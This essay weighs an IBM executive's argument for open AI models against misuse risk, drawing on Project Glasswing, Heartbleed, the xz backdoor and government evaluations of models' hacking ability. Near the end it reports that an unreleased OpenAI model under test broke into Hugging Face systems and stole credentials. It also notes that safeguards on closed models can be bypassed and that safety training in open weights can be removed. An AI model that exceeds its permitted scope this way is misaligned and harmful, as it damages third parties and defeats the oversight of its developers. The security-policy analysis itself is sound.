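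Economists would call models and IBM's software complements, because customers use them together. When one complement gets cheaper, demand for the other usually rises, just as cheap printers help sell ink. IBM therefore has good reason to want models that are cheap and easy to swap. Open models help with both, but IBM can also profit from closed ones.

IBM already uses both open and closed models. In October 2025, six months before Thomas's essay, IBM (2025) announced a partnership with Anthropic to put Claude into some of its software, starting with a programming tool for businesses, then called Project Bob. More than 6,000 people at IBM were already using the tool, and the company said they reported average productivity gains of 45%. According to IBM, the tool could select from Claude, Llama, Granite and Mistral's models.

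The partnership is compatible with a forecast that open models will eventually win, since a company can sell what works today while expecting something else to replace it. It is harder to reconcile with Thomas's later statement that openness is a "design requirement". Thomas could answer that the requirement applies only once AI becomes infrastructure. But he also writes that AI is becoming infrastructure now, and large businesses use IBM's programming tools to maintain the sort of systems he has in mind.

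Thomas's stake in open models is a better reason to check his examples than to dismiss his conclusion, since IBM probably knows more than most critics about how companies adopt open software. He chose markets where companies like Red Hat did well, and he did not mention Windows or the iPhone.

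## Does openness make powerful AI safer against misuse?

In his June 2024 podcast interview, Thomas also answered fear of AI with what he called the "productivity paradox". He said economic growth comes from productivity, population and debt. He thought population and debt could not contribute much more, so growth would have to come from productivity, which he expected AI to supply.

This is a reasonable answer to someone who wants to stop AI altogether. But it supports closed models just as well as open ones, since closed models can also make workers more productive. It also has little to do with misuse, since a country that badly needs growth may still want to keep a hacking tool away from criminals. Thomas addressed misuse more directly in April 2026, after Anthropic announced a model that it considered too dangerous to sell to everyone.

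### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model whose skill at hacking comes from its skill at programming. A model that can understand and change complicated software can also find the mistakes in it. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that the software's developers do not yet know about. These included some "in every major operating system and web browser", according to the 7 April announcement, as quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026).

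Anthropic expected other developers, perhaps including less careful ones, to reach the same level before long, so it restricted the model to give defenders time to fix as many flaws as possible first. It gave access through Project Glasswing to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

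By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organisations. It said it could not yet offer the model to everyone because it lacked safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse, as did every other developer, as far as it knew. Anthropic later developed its Fable models, which block or limit work in risky areas, so that it could sell similar capabilities more widely. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but only vetted organisations can use the Mythos version.

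### Thomas's reply

Thomas published his essay two days after the announcement. He argues that no single company can anticipate every failure or every way an enemy might use a model, so more people should examine it. He writes that "security improves more often through scrutiny than through concealment", a lesson he takes from open-source software and says increasingly applies to AI models.

Thomas writes that open source does not eliminate risk but "changes how risk is managed". He attributes the record of secure software to open foundations together with "serious governance, active maintenance, and broad scrutiny", so publishing the code is only part of what he thinks security requires.

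Thomas does not say whether Anthropic should have released the weights. This matters because he claims that open software is safer than closed software and that a model becomes safer when outsiders can inspect it, and it is easy to confuse these claims with a third, that a model becomes safer when anyone can download it. Someone could accept both of his claims and still think, as Thomas himself may, that publishing Mythos in April would have been reckless.

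### Is open software safer?

Heartbleed is probably the best-known failure of open scrutiny. OpenSSL, a free library that many websites use to encrypt their traffic, has a feature for checking that two computers are still connected. One computer sends a short message and states its length, and the other sends the message back. A programmer forgot to make the software check the stated length. An attacker could send a single word, claim it was 64 kilobytes long, and receive whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, sometimes including passwords and encryption keys.

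The faulty version of OpenSSL came out in March 2012, and for two years anyone could read the code containing the mistake. Researchers at Google and at the Finnish company Codenomicon independently found the mistake, which became public in April 2014. OpenSSL then had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. IBM was among the companies that later paid into a Linux Foundation fund for neglected projects.

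The xz backdoor of 2024 was a deliberate attack. Most versions of Linux include xz, a compression tool that one volunteer had maintained for years. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years making useful contributions, gained the right to publish new versions, and then added hidden code that would have let an attacker take over machines through their remote-login program. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to xz and published a warning on 29 March, before the infected version reached the main stable releases of Linux.

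Openness helped both Freund and the attacker. Freund could investigate because he had the code, and the attacker had gained access to the project by volunteering. The attacker also put part of the malicious script only in the packaged release, where fewer people would look than in the public code repository.

Both cases support Thomas's condition about active maintenance more than openness itself, because the code was open and too few people maintained it. Neither case shows that closed software is safer. Mythos found flaws in every major operating system, which must include Windows, and outsiders would have less chance of catching a similar plot inside a company. Such maintenance is often missing. In RedMonk's *Securing Enterprise Open Source with Coalitions and Clearing Houses* (2026), Gunnar Hellekson of Red Hat estimates that 60% to 70% of a typical company's application software is open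 source with no paid maintainer.

AI has also made it riskier to discuss flaws in public. Matt Hicks, Red Hat's chief executive, told Millward (2026) in *Red Hat CEO Matt Hicks* that open-source developers used to describe flaws freely because few people could turn a description into a working attack. AI can now do this easily for many flaws. Red Hat therefore tries to release the patch first and to share details within "smaller trusted circles", which it once did only for the worst flaws but now has to do by default. Hicks still expects open source to benefit, because exposure forces developers into better habits. He added that closed software has the same problem with less visibility.

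IBM and Red Hat's Project Lightwell embargoes fixes in much the same way. It hides which member reported a flaw and gives members the fix before sending it to a wider network and to the original project, if that project still has a maintainer. IBM says the service uses frontier and open models to find and repair flaws, and also fixes old versions that companies still run. By late August it had made more than 7,500 patches available.

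Thomas wants more people to look for flaws, but many companies cannot keep up with those that people and models have already found. Hellekson admits that many customers cannot use Lightwell yet, because it would only add to their months-long backlog of patches. Anthropic likewise named checking, disclosing and patching flaws, rather than finding them, as the bottleneck. In *IBM Consulting's cyber chief* (Constantin, 2026), Mark Hughes, who runs cybersecurity at IBM Consulting, says that "the answer isn't to just patch everything faster" and advises companies to assume that some defences will fail.

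### What can outsiders learn from a model?

A competent programmer who looked at the right lines of OpenSSL could see what caused the Heartbleed bug and fix it by adding a few more lines. A model's weights contain no lines that can be read and fixed this way, and the same weights that let a model break into computers also let it write ordinary programs. Researchers can partly trace how a model reaches an answer, but they still learn most about its abilities by running it.

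Scrutiny made Linux safer largely because the people who found problems and the people who ran the software both wanted them fixed. Similarly, nearly everyone who uses OpenSSL wants the fix when someone finds a flaw in it. But a model that is good at breaking into banks may be working exactly as its developer intended, and people who want to use it for that will not install a weaker version.

Outside inspection of models is still valuable, and it does not always require the weights. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have tested closed American models with some safeguards switched off to find the limits of what the models could do. Kovacs (December 2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network AISI had built. An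 outside body measured that ability and told the public, although OpenAI has not published either model's weights.

Some research needs the weights, including some by AISI's Model Transparency team. Researchers can do much of it on open models that are not especially dangerous, such as Granite. So although the case for outside inspection is strong, it does little to justify publishing the weights of the most dangerous models.

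### What changes when anyone can download the weights?

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, fix a safeguard that someone has bypassed, and withdraw the model. As AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains, a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but people with the weights can often undo that training easily. If the developer later publishes a safer version, nobody has to switch to it.

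A closed developer can still restrict who uses its models, as two episodes in 2026 show. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the US government told Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their hacking abilities, and asked OpenAI to limit an early preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners. Both companies could comply because they controlled the service. Nobody could have done the same for a model that thousands of people had downloaded. But the customers who lost access to Fable 5 are a good example of the lock-in that Thomas warns about.

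Closed models can also be misused. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), from an international group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that skilled attackers could get past safeguards about half the time with ten attempts. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the full report of February 2026 still concluded that misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models.

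The useful comparison is therefore between what an attacker could do with an open model and what the same attacker could do without one. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) calls the difference marginal risk. It proposes that anyone who warns about open models should name a specific threat, work out how serious it already is without them, and list the existing defences. They should then estimate how much risk open models add and how easily defenders could respond, stating their assumptions. The paper applies these steps to earlier studies and finds that most skipped some of them, and that the research was too thin to show how large the marginal risk was. It also points out that defenders could use the same models to find flaws before attackers do.

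The US government took a similar view that July. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, accepted that open weights could help attackers find and exploit flaws automatically, because more people can get the weights and copies spread easily. But it did not think the evidence justified restrictions, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act. Two years later, MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, complained that the Trump administration's voluntary safety review apparently left out open-weight models, even though developers cannot withdraw them once released.

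CAISI has nonetheless tested at least one of them. In July 2026 it worked with AISI on the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), days before Moonshot AI was due to publish the model's weights. One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The best American closed models averaged 28.5 steps, and two of them finished in six and seven attempts out of ten. Another test used 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The best closed models gained the most serious kind of control in 20 cases on average and Kimi K3 in none, although its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

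Kimi K3 could attack a small, badly protected company by itself once it had initial access, which was beyond the open models that Kapoor and colleagues considered in 2024. Completing the simulation does not mean that the model could break into a well-run bank, because the simulated network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate way in.

The advantage of closed models also does not last long. AISI found that the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well on hacking tasks as closed models from four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry later put the gap at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 leading the open models. Open models can also be very cheap to run. AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

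The case against publishing Mythos's weights in April 2026 was strong when judged by marginal risk. The model was well ahead of anything attackers could download, its partners had only begun to fix the flaws it could find, and people could have removed its safeguards. In a year or two, the same weights might add little risk if other open models have caught up and companies have patched their software. In June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have similar models within six to twelve months. Thomas is therefore right that secrecy cannot protect anyone for long, but a few months of protection can still be useful.

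Thomas argues that the more critical a technology is, the stronger the case for openness. That is plausible for an operating system, where the main danger is that it fails the people who rely on it. People can rely on an AI model in the same way, but a model can also be used as a weapon against people who never chose to use it. Thomas does not discuss how to weigh these two dangers.

### Open models in defence

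The best recent evidence for Thomas's view comes from an attack on Hugging Face. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into part of the company's systems, stole credentials and moved between several groups of machines over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions with leading closed models. The services blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on their own machines and did in hours what would normally have taken days. Running the model themselves also meant they did not have to send the stolen credentials to another company.

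Hugging Face's business includes hosting open models, so it had reason to tell this story. Even so, it said the experience was not an argument against safeguards on closed models, and it advised defenders to have their own capable model ready before an attack.

Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the attacker was one of its unreleased models, as Willison recounts. The company had been testing the model on hacking exercises. The incident is a strong example of Thomas's claim that no single company can foresee every failure. But publishing the weights might not have prevented the attack, and it would have let other people run the model with less supervision.

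The incident does show that defenders need good models they can control. GLM-5.2 was good enough for this job, although it was well behind Mythos in AISI's tests. A company can therefore get much of the defensive benefit from open models that lag the frontier, even if nobody releases the strongest ones.

### Vetted access

A developer can also give selected outsiders more access than the public gets. Project Glasswing does this for defenders. Its partners can run Mythos on their own code but do not receive the weights, so the project spreads the model's benefits more than it spreads understanding of how the model works. Evaluators such as AISI provide some outside scrutiny. A developer could go further and let approved researchers study the weights on its own computers, where the weights would be harder to copy.

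This would meet much of what Thomas asks for, but he would be right to raise two weaknesses. First, access expands slowly. Glasswing had roughly 200 organisations after its June expansion, while Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Security teams can now apply through a separate verification programme, but a volunteer like the one who maintained xz may not have the time or the paperwork. Second, somebody has to choose who gets access. If Anthropic chooses, it can favour its customers and exclude its critics, which is close to the concentration of power that Thomas objected to in 2024. An independent body could set the rules instead, but it would need people who understand the models, many of whom work for the developers.

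IBM already benefits from this arrangement. It was not one of Glasswing's launch partners, but IBM (2026) described itself as a member on 20 May, less than six weeks after Thomas's essay. It has since used Mythos in its own security research. According to EconoTimes' *Cisco and IBM Plan Distinct Cybersecurity Uses for Claude Mythos* (2026), it also plans to build the model into Concert Protect, a product that would scan customers' code and suggest repairs. IBM hopes to put the product on general sale in early 2027. Customers could accept or reject each repair but not inspect the model that proposed it.
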